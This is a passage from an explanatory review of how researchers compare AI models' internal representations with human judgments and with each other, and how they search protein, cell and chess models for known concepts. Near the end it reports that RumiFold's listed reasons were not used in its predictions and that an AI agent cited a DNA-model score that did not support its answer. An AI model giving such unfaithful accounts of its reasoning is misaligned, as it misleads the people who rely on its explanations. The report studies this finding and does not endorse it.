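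P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

The more alike b and c are, the more likely the model is to leave out a. The temperature T sets how random the choices are. The model always keeps the most similar pair together when T is very low, and leaves out each item a third of the time when T is very high.

Suppose a model gives a cat and a fox a similarity of 2, the cat and a starfish 1, and the fox and the starfish 0. At T = 1, it would pick the starfish as the odd one out 67% of the time, the fox 24% and the cat 9%. Most people also pick the starfish. But *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that, for three such photographs, most vision models chose the cat because they relied more on background colour and texture.

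The largest collection of these judgments is THINGS, which has 4.7 million choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that the similarities implied by people's choices match brain responses as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. So people seem to share a way of organising everyday objects, although two people who see the same three pictures pick the same one only about two thirds of the time.

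### Making vision models more human-like

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere used THINGS to change how vision models organise images, with a method called AligNet (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in *Nature* in 2025). They froze a strong vision model and trained only a small adjustment to its embeddings to make its choices match people's, because retraining a large model on the few images in THINGS would make it overfit and lose other skills. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of THINGS choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing and a noise ceiling of 66.7%. It then made millions of odd-one-out choices about a much larger set of photographs, and the researchers trained other models to imitate its choices.

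To test the results, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgments from 473 people. On questions that required broad distinctions, such as which of three unrelated objects didn't belong, the original models matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the adjusted models 66% to 69%. Individual people matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The adjusted models could exceed this because a majority choice is less noisy than one person's choice. They also tended to be uncertain about the questions that people took longest to answer.

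The adjusted models agreed more with people and were also more accurate. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the models on labelled photographs after showing them one example of each category, and the adjusted models did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy also rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points on photographs that researchers had selected for fooling image classifiers. One model had internally placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and the adjustment moved the lizards towards other animals. This may explain the improvement, since such a change should help a model recognise animals from one example.

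The method may not carry over to protein embeddings. The teacher could extend people's judgments to a million new images because these showed the same sort of everyday objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgment is flawed and contradictory, and that perfect agreement with it may not be desirable.

### Does the best-fitting model resemble us most?

AligNet's teacher needed an adjustment before it agreed well with people, and many studies adjust every model in this way before comparing them. Researchers multiply a model's embeddings by a matrix chosen to fit people's answers as closely as possible. The matrix can amplify what matters to people and suppress the rest. For embeddings of 1,000 numbers, it has a million adjustable entries. A high score afterwards shows that the embeddings contained the information needed to predict people's choices, but not that the model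 already organised things as people do.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such a comparison can at least identify the right model. Nobody knows which model is right for people, so they used artificial participants. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million THINGS judgments and set each model's temperature so that its choices were as variable as people's. Then they generated choices from one of the models, refitted all 20 from scratch to those choices, and checked which one best predicted choices about new images. A reliable method would pick the model that had generated the data.

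The comparison often failed to identify the model that had generated the data. With a few thousand choices to learn from, it picked the true model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. With 100,000 choices it was right less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it was right less than 80% of the time. When Avitan and Golan added ten more candidates, the success rate levelled off near 70%. The mistakes were also systematic. The comparison repeatedly picked a version of OpenAI's CLIP model for data that other models had generated, and the models that the adjustment had changed most were among the hardest to identify.

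Cutting every model's embeddings to 500 dimensions made no difference, which suggests that the winning models did not win by having more dimensions to adjust. A less flexible adjustment made the true model easier to identify but made every model worse at predicting people's choices, so a researcher who chooses the method with the highest scores will get the one that is worst at telling models apart.

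Comparisons with real people are harder still, because none of the candidate models exactly reproduces the human mind. Scientific domains also have far less data. The survey of 143 experts on molecular similarity produced 14,300 answers, and drug companies are unlikely to pay for millions. It would help to follow one of Avitan and Golan's suggestions and choose items on which the candidate models disagree most, rather than random ones, since questions that every model answers alike can't distinguish between the models.

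### What can replace the human table

Anyone can have an opinion about how a molecule smells. In *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, Huang and Sun (2026) used people's ratings of how intense, pleasant and familiar molecules smelled to build a table of how similar the molecules were to each other. They first checked whether people agreed enough for a comparison with models to be useful. When they split the participants into two groups at random, the groups' tables typically correlated at 0.74 in one dataset, with 55 people and 476 molecules, and at 0.86 in another, with 1,119 people and 73 molecules. The tables of two chemistry models, MoLFormer and ChemBERTa, correlated with people's at only about 0.02 in the first dataset and 0.12 in the second. A much older method, which lists the fragments each molecule contains, did slightly better in both.

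Noise in the ratings can't easily explain such a gap, so these models organise molecules differently from the people who smelled them. Nobody trained the models to predict smells, so this difference doesn't show that their chemistry is poor. The human table is also rather crude, since lemon and rose could get the same three ratings and still smell nothing alike. For 63 molecules that appeared in both datasets, the two human tables correlated at only 0.33, so the human standard itself depended on how researchers had collected it.

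The public can't provide such ratings for most properties of molecules, materials and proteins, so one alternative is to use experts' judgments. *Bridging Chemists and AI* (2026) compares several ways of representing chemical reactions by how well they reproduce chemists' ratings of synthesis routes, which are recipes for making a molecule. The simplest representation matched the chemists best, ahead of two more sophisticated ones. Most of the confusion was between routes the chemists rated "good" and those they rated "plausible". A company can use these results to choose software that ranks routes as its chemists do, but finding out which routes work requires testing them in a laboratory.

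A formula can also replace human similarity judgments. *Structure-Aware Fusion with Progressive Injection for Multimodal Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) checks whether a model's distances between molecules follow standard chemical measures, such as the share of structural features that two molecules have in common or the size of the largest piece they share. The formula works on any molecule and takes very little computation. But a model scores well by reproducing what chemists can already calculate. If it placed two very different structures close together because both bind to the same protein, its score would go down.

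The remaining option is to compare models with one another. This needs no human judgments, so researchers can apply it to any data that both models can process.

### Fifty-nine scientific models

To compare models, researchers often use *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for neural networks. Suppose two models embed the same n items. Put the first model's embeddings in the rows of a matrix X and the second's in the rows of Y. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the inner product of every pair of embeddings, which is large when the two point the same way. Subtracting the averages of the rows and columns gives the centred tables K̄ and L̄, and

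CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

Here ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of ⟨K̄, K̄⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each embedding is a single number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. For example, if one model places three molecules at −1, 0 and 1 and another places them at −1, −1 and 2, the correlation is 0.87 and CKA is 0.75. Rotating a model's embeddings or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the score unchanged.

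*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of this kind in science. It covers 59 models, including general language models such as Qwen3 and scientific foundation models, which learn from large scientific datasets and which researchers reuse for many tasks. Some models take molecules as strings of text, some take the positions of atoms, and others take protein sequences or structures. The researchers gave the models structures from five datasets: QM9 (small molecules), OMol25 (larger and more varied molecules), OMat24 and sAlex (inorganic materials), and the Protein Data Bank. They then used four measures to compare the embeddings from the models' last hidden layers.

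| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| CKNNA, a local version of CKA | Whether two models agree on each item's closest neighbours |
| Distance correlation | Whether distances between all the items rise and fall together in two models |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many numbers it takes to describe a model's embeddings |
| Information imbalance | How well one model's nearest neighbours predict the other's, measured in each direction |

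Models with very different inputs had a good deal in common. On small molecules, text-based models and models of atoms in space were more alike than the most similar pairs of vision and language models in earlier work. Even general language models were similar to the others when they received molecules as text, though their embeddings were close to noise when they received raw atomic coordinates. Protein sequence models and protein structure models were nearly twice as alike as the most similar pairs of small-molecule models with different inputs. Some of that similarity may be built into the comparison, which includes ESM3, for instance, as both a sequence model and a structure model.

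Within each dataset, most of the models' embeddings also had similar intrinsic dimensions, despite the models' different designs. Embeddings of QM9's small molecules could be described with only about five numbers, and those of the more varied OMat24 and OMol25 with about ten.

The main finding was that more accurate models were more alike. On materials from OMat24, the lower a model's error in predicting energy, the closer its embeddings were to those of the most accurate model, Meta's UMA Medium. On small molecules, more accurate models were likewise closer to a version of Orb V3. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality, as the theoretical case for convergence predicts.

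Shared training data may explain part of the trend. UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, among other datasets, and so were many of the models close to it. Training on OMat24 would both reduce a model's error on OMat24 and make its embeddings more like UMA's, whether or not either model had captured anything deeper. The study found that training data shaped embeddings of familiar materials more than a model's design did. But the trend also appeared within families of models that differed mainly in size, which shared data can't explain as easily. Accuracy here means agreement with energies from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are approximations, so a model could match them perfectly and still inherit their errors.

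MACE-OFF was an exception to the trend. It predicted the energies of QM9 molecules well, but its embeddings weren't much like those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that it had learned a solution that works for those molecules but transfers poorly, since Orb V3 did much better than MACE-OFF on a more diverse set of molecules. However, MACE-OFF's embeddings might have looked unusual anyway, because it was trained on small molecules and most of the other models of atoms were trained on materials. Its embeddings would also have looked unusual if it had learned something correct that the other models had missed. The evidence for a problem with MACE-OFF therefore depended on having correct answers for the second set of molecules.

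### Alike where they know least

The most important result for an evaluator is that models can have similar embeddings even when they perform badly on inputs that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those they were trained on. Most of the models of atoms had learned from materials, so the large molecules in OMol25 were unfamiliar to them. On familiar materials, the weaker models had made different mistakes, and their embeddings contained different information. On OMol25, nearly all the models did badly, yet their embeddings contained almost the same information, as measured by information imbalance. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a representation that leaves out key features of the molecules. The remaining similarity depended mainly on the models' designs and no longer on their training data.

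Two models can agree because both lack information. If they represented only the number of atoms in an unfamiliar molecule, both would place a 50-atom drug next to a 50-atom poison and far from a 200-atom version of the drug. Their similarity tables would be identical, so they would get a perfect RSA score. Two better models, one that had picked up electric charge and another that had picked up shape, would score lower even though they represent more about the molecule.

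Models can therefore look most alike on the inputs where their predictions are worst. An evaluator who uses agreement among models in place of human judgment would then be most confident about the inputs that most need checking. Edamadaka and colleagues could recognise the collapse because they had the correct energies for OMol25 and could see that the errors were large. For a new class of material with no calculated energies, an evaluator could easily mistake the same similarity scores for a consensus.

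The evaluator can still check whether an input is unfamiliar without an answer key. When Edamadaka and colleagues plotted the embeddings, the OMol25 molecules fell well outside the cluster of materials. A sensible rule would be to ignore agreement among models on inputs outside the region where somebody has checked their accuracy.

### When measures disagree

The collapse also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. By the global measures, the models were more alike on the unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials, but they were less alike by CKNNA, which compares only close neighbours. These results can both be true because the measures capture different kinds of similarity.

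A small example shows how far apart measures can get. Suppose two models each place six molecules on a line.

| Molecules | Positions in the first model | Positions in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Two alcohols | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Two sugars | 10 and 11 | 30 and 31 |
| Two fats | 30 and 31 | 10 and 11 |

Every molecule has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours gives a perfect 1. But the models differ on whether sugars or fats are closer to alcohols. CKA is 0.02 and RSA is 0.04, which would suggest that the models have almost nothing in common. The nearest-neighbour score matters for finding a substitute for a given molecule, while CKA and RSA matter for mapping all of chemistry.

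There is much the same disagreement over whether vision and language models converge. Gröger and colleagues measured the correlation between language models' ability and their similarity to vision models. After they corrected for model size, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they measured similarity with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when they counted shared neighbours. However, Shi and colleagues point to evidence that the overlap between vision and language models' neighbours falls sharply when researchers add more items but keep counting the same number of neighbours. An item's ten nearest neighbours are a fairly broad group in a set of a thousand items but near-duplicates in a set of a million, where two models' groupings must match in very fine detail to include the same ones.

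Researchers usually can't tell which measure is right because they don't know the correct table of similarities. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found a case where it is known. Phoneticians describe vowels by two resonances of the vocal tract, which software can measure directly from a recording. The distances between vowels on these two scales give a reference table that does not depend on any AI model. Khaous and Wisniewski used it to score 27 representations of speech in fifteen languages.

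| What they compared with the measured vowels | Typical RSA score |
|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Simple sound-frequency features, with no learning | 0.85 |
| Untrained networks with random settings | 0.50 |
| A model trained on images | 0.33 |

In the last two rows, an untrained network scores 0.5 and a model that has never processed speech scores 0.33. Without these baselines, a score of 0.5 might look like moderate success. Any study that uses RSA on molecules or proteins needs the same kind of baseline, such as an untrained version of each model.

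The choice of measure mattered less than the choice of vowels. RSA, CKA and a third measure ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, although they agreed less about the trained models alone. In English, the trained models beat the simple features by about 0.05. When Khaous and Wisniewski compared random selections of five vowels, that lead typically differed by 0.15 between two selections, nearly three times its size. The ranking of the trained models was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.31 between selections. Merging similar vowels into broader categories raised the scores of weak models the most, which made them look closer to the strong ones.

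These numbers are for vowels, but removing benzene from the four molecules had a similar effect. When researchers compare a chemistry model with experts, a different choice of molecules could reverse the result. Khaous and Wisniewski found that no summary of the selection, such as how many vowels it contained or how widely they were spread, could replace the full list. They recommend publishing that list and the rule for including items. An evaluator could also recalculate the score on many random subsets to see whether the conclusion holds.

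Other work in 2026 tries to improve the measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* describes new indices that compare only the order of distances, such as whether a molecule is closer to a second molecule than to a third, so they don't depend on the scale of the embeddings. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses the ReSi benchmark, which tests measures against behaviour. It checks whether, among networks that differ only in their random starting points, pairs with more similar representations also make more similar predictions. This gives researchers an outside standard, but it is debatable because two models can produce the same answers from different representations.

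Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, object to single scores altogether, because people can't learn from a score of 0.8 which features two models share. They separate two questions that a single score combines: whether a formula can translate the first model's embeddings into the second's, and whether the individual concepts in the two models match one to one. In their experiments, training for one didn't reliably achieve the other. To check their measure, they showed people the images that most strongly activated a concept in one model, and asked which of two sets of images came from the matching concept in another. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times higher for concepts with a high alignment score than for those with a low one. This check worked because people could see what the images had in common, which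 is much harder with a set of proteins.

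## Searching scientific models for concepts people know

People can't see what fifty proteins have in common by looking at them, but biologists have recorded a great deal about individual proteins. In Swiss-Prot, a hand-curated database, experts mark the amino acids that carry out chemical reactions, those that bind metals, and the *domains*, which are stretches of protein that fold and work as a unit. Researchers can search a model's embeddings for these concepts. The search covers what Schut and colleagues call M∩H, the knowledge that the machine and people share, and it can show that a model has some of our concepts.

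### Probes

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read one chosen concept out of another model's representations. To build a probe for zinc binding, they would run many proteins through the large model, collect the embedding r of each amino acid, and look up in Swiss-Prot which amino acids bind zinc. The simplest probe then learns a list of weights v and an offset b, so that

P(concept present) = σ(v · r + b)

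The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an embedding is (2, −1), the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and the offset is −0.5. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the probe gives an 88% chance that this amino acid binds zinc. The large model stays fixed throughout, and researchers test the probe on proteins that weren't in its training data.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 1% of amino acids bind zinc, a probe that labels every amino acid as non-binding is 99% accurate. A powerful probe might also learn to infer the concept from the amino-acid sequence even if the model does not represent it, so researchers keep probes simple and can compare them with probes trained on the raw input.

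### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that someone thought to look for. Inspecting individual neurons doesn't solve this, because one neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* represents each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature will respond to only one thing.

It has two parts. The encoder turns an embedding x into a longer list of features z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

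z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b so that x̂ comes as close as possible to x while most entries of z stay at zero. Without that restriction, the longer list could simply copy the embedding. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two common ways to impose it. One adds a penalty for activity:

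loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features' sizes, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. The other way is to keep only the k largest features. If the encoder produces (0.1, 3.0, 0.2, 2.0, 0.4) and k is 2, the list becomes (0, 3.0, 0, 2.0, 0). The decoder then rebuilds the embedding from 3 times the second feature's direction plus 2 times the fourth's. The autoencoder for ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion parameters, turns each embedding of 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active for any one amino acid.

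This training uses no biological labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. The rebuilding also loses some information. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers using a language model's original embeddings did at least as well as those using autoencoder features. They conclude that autoencoders are mainly useful for discovering concepts nobody specified in advance. A probe is usually better for testing whether a model encodes a concept already chosen, such as zinc binding.

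### Matching features to a database

To label a feature, researchers compare the places where it is active with the places where a database records a concept. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on the concept. *Recall* is the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature catches. The F1 score combines them and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

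Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, count precision by amino acid and recall by domain. Suppose a feature is active on 50 amino acids, 40 of which lie in zinc fingers, a type of small domain. Its precision is 0.8. If the data contain 20 zinc fingers and the feature is active somewhere in 12 of them, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.69. If those 20 zinc fingers contain 500 amino acids in total, counting recall by amino acid instead would give 40/500, or 0.08, and F1 would drop to 0.15. With an F1 threshold of 0.5, the feature would pass only if recall were counted by domain.

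Parsan and colleagues applied their rule to two versions of ESM-2, a family of protein language models. In the version with 3 billion parameters, features matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts with an F1 above 0.5. In the version with 8 million parameters, they matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. Both autoencoders had 20,480 features, so the larger model's advantage didn't come from having more features. Its features matched about 76% of domains but at most 16% of motifs, which are short patterns. Over 2,400 pairs of features and concepts passed the threshold, so each matched concept had more than ten features on average, rather than the hoped-for one.

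With 20,480 features, some will match a concept by luck. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) controlled for this in *RumiFold*, which describes a general language model they trained to predict protein structures from its own internal states and to answer questions about proteins. They labeled a feature only if it predicted a concept on new proteins better than an untrained autoencoder of the same size did. By this rule, 13.7% of RumiFold's features received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained autoencoder, so luck might account for about one label in twelve.

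Lu and colleagues' 13.7% is the share of features that match a concept, while Parsan and colleagues' 49% (233 out of 476) is the share of concepts that match a feature, so the two figures aren't comparable. A model could have a feature for every concept in Swiss-Prot even if most of its features matched no concept.

A higher share of labelled features doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents biology better, either. RumiFold receives its input from another protein model, ESM-C, and 21.3% of the features in that input were labelled. Most of these labelled features detected families of related proteins. RumiFold had fewer labelled features, but it had dedicated features for 19 of 69 types of active site, the part of an enzyme where reactions happen, compared with 7 for ESM-C.

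### What an unlabelled feature might be

About 86% of RumiFold's features have no label, for which there are several possible reasons.

| Possible explanation | How to investigate |
|---|---|
| Noise from training the autoencoder | Train another one from a different random start and look for the same feature |
| An artefact of the data, such as a family with many near-identical proteins | Remove the near-duplicates and see whether the feature still responds consistently |
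| Known biology that the database doesn't record | Compare the feature with other measurements, such as the protein's shape |
| Unknown biology | Use the feature to predict the result of a new experiment |

Some features may be noise, since Parsan and colleagues point to evidence that autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data. Lu and colleagues' method also counts a missing Swiss-Prot entry as a mismatch, so their 13.7% is a lower bound.

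Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested whether features track the local shape of a protein, which databases describe only coarsely. For each of 10,240 features in a layer of the smallest ESM-2 model, they trained a classifier to predict where the feature would be active, using 44 measurements of the surrounding 21 amino acids. Most of these measured how the protein's backbone curves, twists and comes into contact with itself. In the fourth of the model's six layers, the classifiers did better than chance for 93% of features, compared with 61% for database labels.

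Most of the features that geometry predicted better than chance were still predicted poorly. On a scale where chance is about 0.01 and perfect prediction is 1, only 18% of these features in that layer scored above 0.3, compared with 5% in the second layer and 8% in the sixth. An amino acid's place in the sequence also predicted the activity of 79% of the fourth layer's features better than chance. This might be an artefact, or it might reflect real signals at the ends of proteins.

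The strong cases are more informative. Four features had the same database label, for a domain found in some enzymes, but each was active in a different part of the domain. Shape could predict all four well, so the features seem to divide the domain more finely than the database does. But the shapes came from AlphaFold, itself an AI model trained on protein data, so some of the agreement could reflect shared errors. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and checked a few features against experimentally measured structures.

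### When one AI system labels another's features

Experts can't inspect 16,384 features by hand, so ESMC's developers had GPT-5 write a description of each one. In the usual procedure, as Peng and colleagues outline it, a language model receives examples that activate a feature strongly and others that don't, and proposes a concept that the first group shares. A language model then marks which new examples fit that concept, and researchers measure how well the marks match the feature's activity.

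Few people could spot a bad description of a protein feature, and GPT-5 learned its biology from the same literature and databases that researchers would use to check its descriptions. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, warn that language models may do well on tests of gene annotation partly because curated databases shaped both their training and the tests. The models do worse on genes with no known relatives. For the same reason, GPT-5 could easily mislabel a feature that represents unknown biology, giving it the name of the most similar known concept.

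In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used these features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier given only which 64 features were most active in each protein was right 79% of the time, and adding the features' strengths raised this to 86%. BLASTp, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, was right 80% of the time. When Hu and colleagues left a class out of training, the features still identified the broader type of enzyme in 48% of cases, compared with 27% for short fragments of sequence.

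These results are good evidence that the features carry information about what enzymes do, but not that GPT-5's descriptions are right, because the classifier never used the descriptions. The support for the descriptions is that they look sensible. For example, the description of the most informative feature for hydrolases (enzymes that split molecules using water) mentions a well-known arrangement of three amino acids found in many hydrolases. But by Hu and colleagues' measure, knowing whether this feature is active removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty over whether an enzyme is a hydrolase.

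Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain errors and recommend that experts check the most important ones. Researchers could also test a description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new proteins, relying on a database or a structure measurement for the judgment instead of a language model.

### Chess concepts from layer to layer

Where researchers look in a model can also affect whether they find a concept. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched an 18-layer chess model for six ideas that players use, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The model plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. One of their probes adapts the method Schut and colleagues used to extract new concepts from AlphaZero.

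The probes were trained on pairs of positions, one with the concept and one without, so guessing would be right half the time. In early layers, they detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy then fell for all three kinds of probe, typically to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which are closest to the choice of move, drift towards "alien representations".

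The probes' lower accuracy in later layers could have a more ordinary explanation than the model thinking about chess in an alien way. Early layers stay close to the arrangement of the pieces, from which a probe may be able to detect a knight outpost by itself. A probe trained on the raw board would show how much the model contributes. Later layers evaluate moves, and by then the model may have used the concept and discarded it, as someone adding up a bill can forget the individual prices. Low accuracy at layer 15 shows only that these probes couldn't read the concept there.

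Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%, and it fell for the other concepts too. They take this to mean that the model relies on memorised patterns, which fits with its much weaker play in Chess960. But the probes were trained only on ordinary chess, so they may have learned patterns that accompany outposts in ordinary chess but not in Chess960. Training the probes on Chess960 could separate these explanations. Lomasov and colleagues tried this and got low scores, but they had only 40 positions per concept, so the scores are hard to interpret.

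### Weaker results for cells and genomes

Protein models are the most successful case. Geneformer and scGPT learn from the activity of genes in millions of individual cells, and biologists want to know whether these models represent which genes control which others. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a study of the models' internal workings that mostly found *co-expression*, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells. Two genes can be co-expressed without either controlling the other. If gene A switches on both B and C, B and C will be active together, but switching off B won't affect C.

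The models' predictions have the same weakness. Cai and colleagues review several comparisons in which simple linear models, or even the average of the training data, predicted the effects of altering a gene at least as well as foundation models did. The scoring may explain part of this result, since several deep-learning models beat simple baselines under a more careful measure. Models that take DNA sequences as input have a related problem. Enformer predicts signals of gene regulation well across the genome, but it often gets wrong whether a difference between two people's DNA raises or lowers a gene's activity. In each case, training rewards a model for predicting what occurs together, which doesn't require it to represent causes.

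Searches for known concepts can also produce false alarms, because researchers can test so many hypotheses. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, had an AI agent propose and test 141 hypotheses about how scGPT and Geneformer arrange genes in their embeddings. One was that a gene and its regulator lie closer together than other pairs when distance is measured along the curved surface on which the embeddings lie. Even if every hypothesis were false, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would pass about seven.

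Kendiukhov compared each result with what chance or a simpler explanation would produce. The weakest control shuffled the embeddings. A stronger one compared only pairs of genes with similar co-expression, so that co-expression wouldn't be mistaken for regulation. About 70 hypotheses clearly failed, roughly 27 passed their main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest test, which required beating every control at once. One measure of curvature improved predictions in all 24 of its tests but failed the comparison with stricter controls in all six groups of data.

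The most robust finding was that the genes a regulator activates and those it represses tend to occupy different parts of the embedding space. This held in all 22 tests, but the method also used a database of known regulators, so the result can't be attributed to the model's embeddings alone. Under the strictest test, the evidence was strong mainly in immune tissue. Kendiukhov suggests that immune cells may have more distinct genetic programmes, or that biologists may have recorded them better. If better records explain the difference, a model could represent lung biology equally well and still score lower because the reference data for lung are worse.

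### Present but unused

Even a concept that passes every control may have no effect on the model's answers. For example, a model might turn each input into two numbers and calculate its output from only the first. A probe could read a concept perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would never change an answer.

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers intervene on its internal states and observe how the output changes. They can remove a feature, strengthen or weaken it, or corrupt the input and then restore the original internal state in one place. They also need a control, since any large enough disturbance will change the output.

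| Study | Intervention | Result | Same intervention on a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsan and colleagues | Weaken a feature that tracks how strongly amino acids repel water | The predicted surface of the protein myoglobin that touches water grows by 31.5% | Less than 1% change for random features |
| Lu and colleagues | Replace an enzyme's catalytic amino acids, which carry out its reaction, and their neighbours | RumiFold stops calling 32% of enzymes catalytic | 3% for other amino acids |
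| Lu and colleagues | Keep the replacements but restore the internal states at those positions | 90% of the lost answers return | 3% when restoring other positions |
| Lu and colleagues | Add the direction for a function to proteins that lack it | RumiFold names that function for 9% to 76% of proteins, depending on the function | Never for a random direction |

The restoration experiment is the most convincing because it shows that a few internal states at the right positions are enough to restore the answer. The steering experiment on myoglobin involved one feature and one protein. In a broader test, Setlur and colleagues found that removing a feature often changed ESM-2's predictions of which parts of a protein are in contact, in the way the feature's geometric label suggested.

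These interventions are also imprecise. When Lu and colleagues added a function, RumiFold kept only 14% to 57% of the other functions it had named before, compared with 84% to 89% after a random change. When they removed a function's direction in the other experiments, RumiFold still named the function for 88% of proteins. RumiFold probably stores the information in several places, so a failed removal isn't proof that the concept is unused. Lu and colleagues didn't intervene on the autoencoder features, so the labels on 13.7% of them are evidence that the model represents those concepts, but not that it uses them.

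A model can also apply a concept differently from the way people do. A real enzyme usually loses most of its activity when its catalytic amino acids are replaced, but RumiFold still classified 68% of the altered enzymes as catalytic. Lu and colleagues reply that the question was deliberately coarse and that an altered enzyme still has the overall form of an enzyme. But when they tested single changes that laboratories had found to reduce or abolish activity, RumiFold's classification changed in only 12% of cases, compared with 7% for harmless changes. For RumiFold, "catalytic" seems to mean mostly "the kind of protein that is an enzyme", whereas a biochemist would also want to know whether this particular protein works.

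Researchers still need to intervene on a model that gives its reasons, because it may not have used them. Lu and colleagues had RumiFold list a protein's important amino acids before predicting its function. Replacing the listed positions with random ones didn't change its accuracy, so RumiFold wasn't using the details of its list. Cai and colleagues describe an AI agent that named the correct gene behind a cholesterol-related variant and cited a score from the DNA model AlphaGenome, although AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. They also report that BioReason, which feeds a DNA model's embeddings into a language model, was as accurate with shuffled biological inputs as with the real ones.

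### Explaining the model or the world

Posner and colleagues object that all of this work interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". Models are trained to predict, and they can predict well without representing what causes their observations. One model, for example, forecast planetary orbits without learning Newton's laws. If so, even a perfect account of a model's features could be describing its shortcuts. This does little harm when biologists already have the concept, because they can check the feature against what they know. It is a serious problem for unlabelled features, since no one can tell a discovery from a quirk of the model just by looking inside it.

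A feature found in a scientific model can suggest an experiment. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) studied nanobodies, small antibody fragments that are more useful if they withstand heat. They trained an ESM-2 model on the melting temperatures of 522 nanobodies, then used a sparse autoencoder and a linear probe to find the features that contributed most to its predictions. Some of these features marked amino acids that biologists already knew to be stabilising, including one that forms a chemical bond across the protein. Others pointed to new candidates, such as a methionine in the protein's core.

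Murakami and colleagues then used physics simulations to estimate how nine mutations would affect stability. The direction of the effect matched the probe's prediction for eight of them. Random guessing would match at least eight about 2% of the time, but six of the mutations were at neighbouring positions in two nanobodies, so they weren't nine independent tests. The simulations also predicted that methionine would help most at position 41, which the feature had highlighted, while the probe predicted a larger gain at position 42. Murakami and colleagues couldn't interpret several of the most important features. Still, a physics simulation is a more independent check than a second protein language model would be, and a laboratory could now test these mutations.

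Lu and colleagues tested RumiFold on TMEM68, a human protein they had kept out of its training. Experiments in 2023 had shown that TMEM68 makes a type of fat and stops working without one particular histidine. When RumiFold predicted the protein's function, it gave that histidine more weight than any of the other 323 amino acids, and erasing the histidine from its internal states lowered its confidence that the protein was catalytic from 0.85 to 0.65. But comparing TMEM68 with related enzymes would have pointed to the same histidine, and Lu and colleagues chose this example themselves. Across 369 enzymes, the weight RumiFold gave an amino acid identified active sites only about as well as the amino acid's depth in the protein did.

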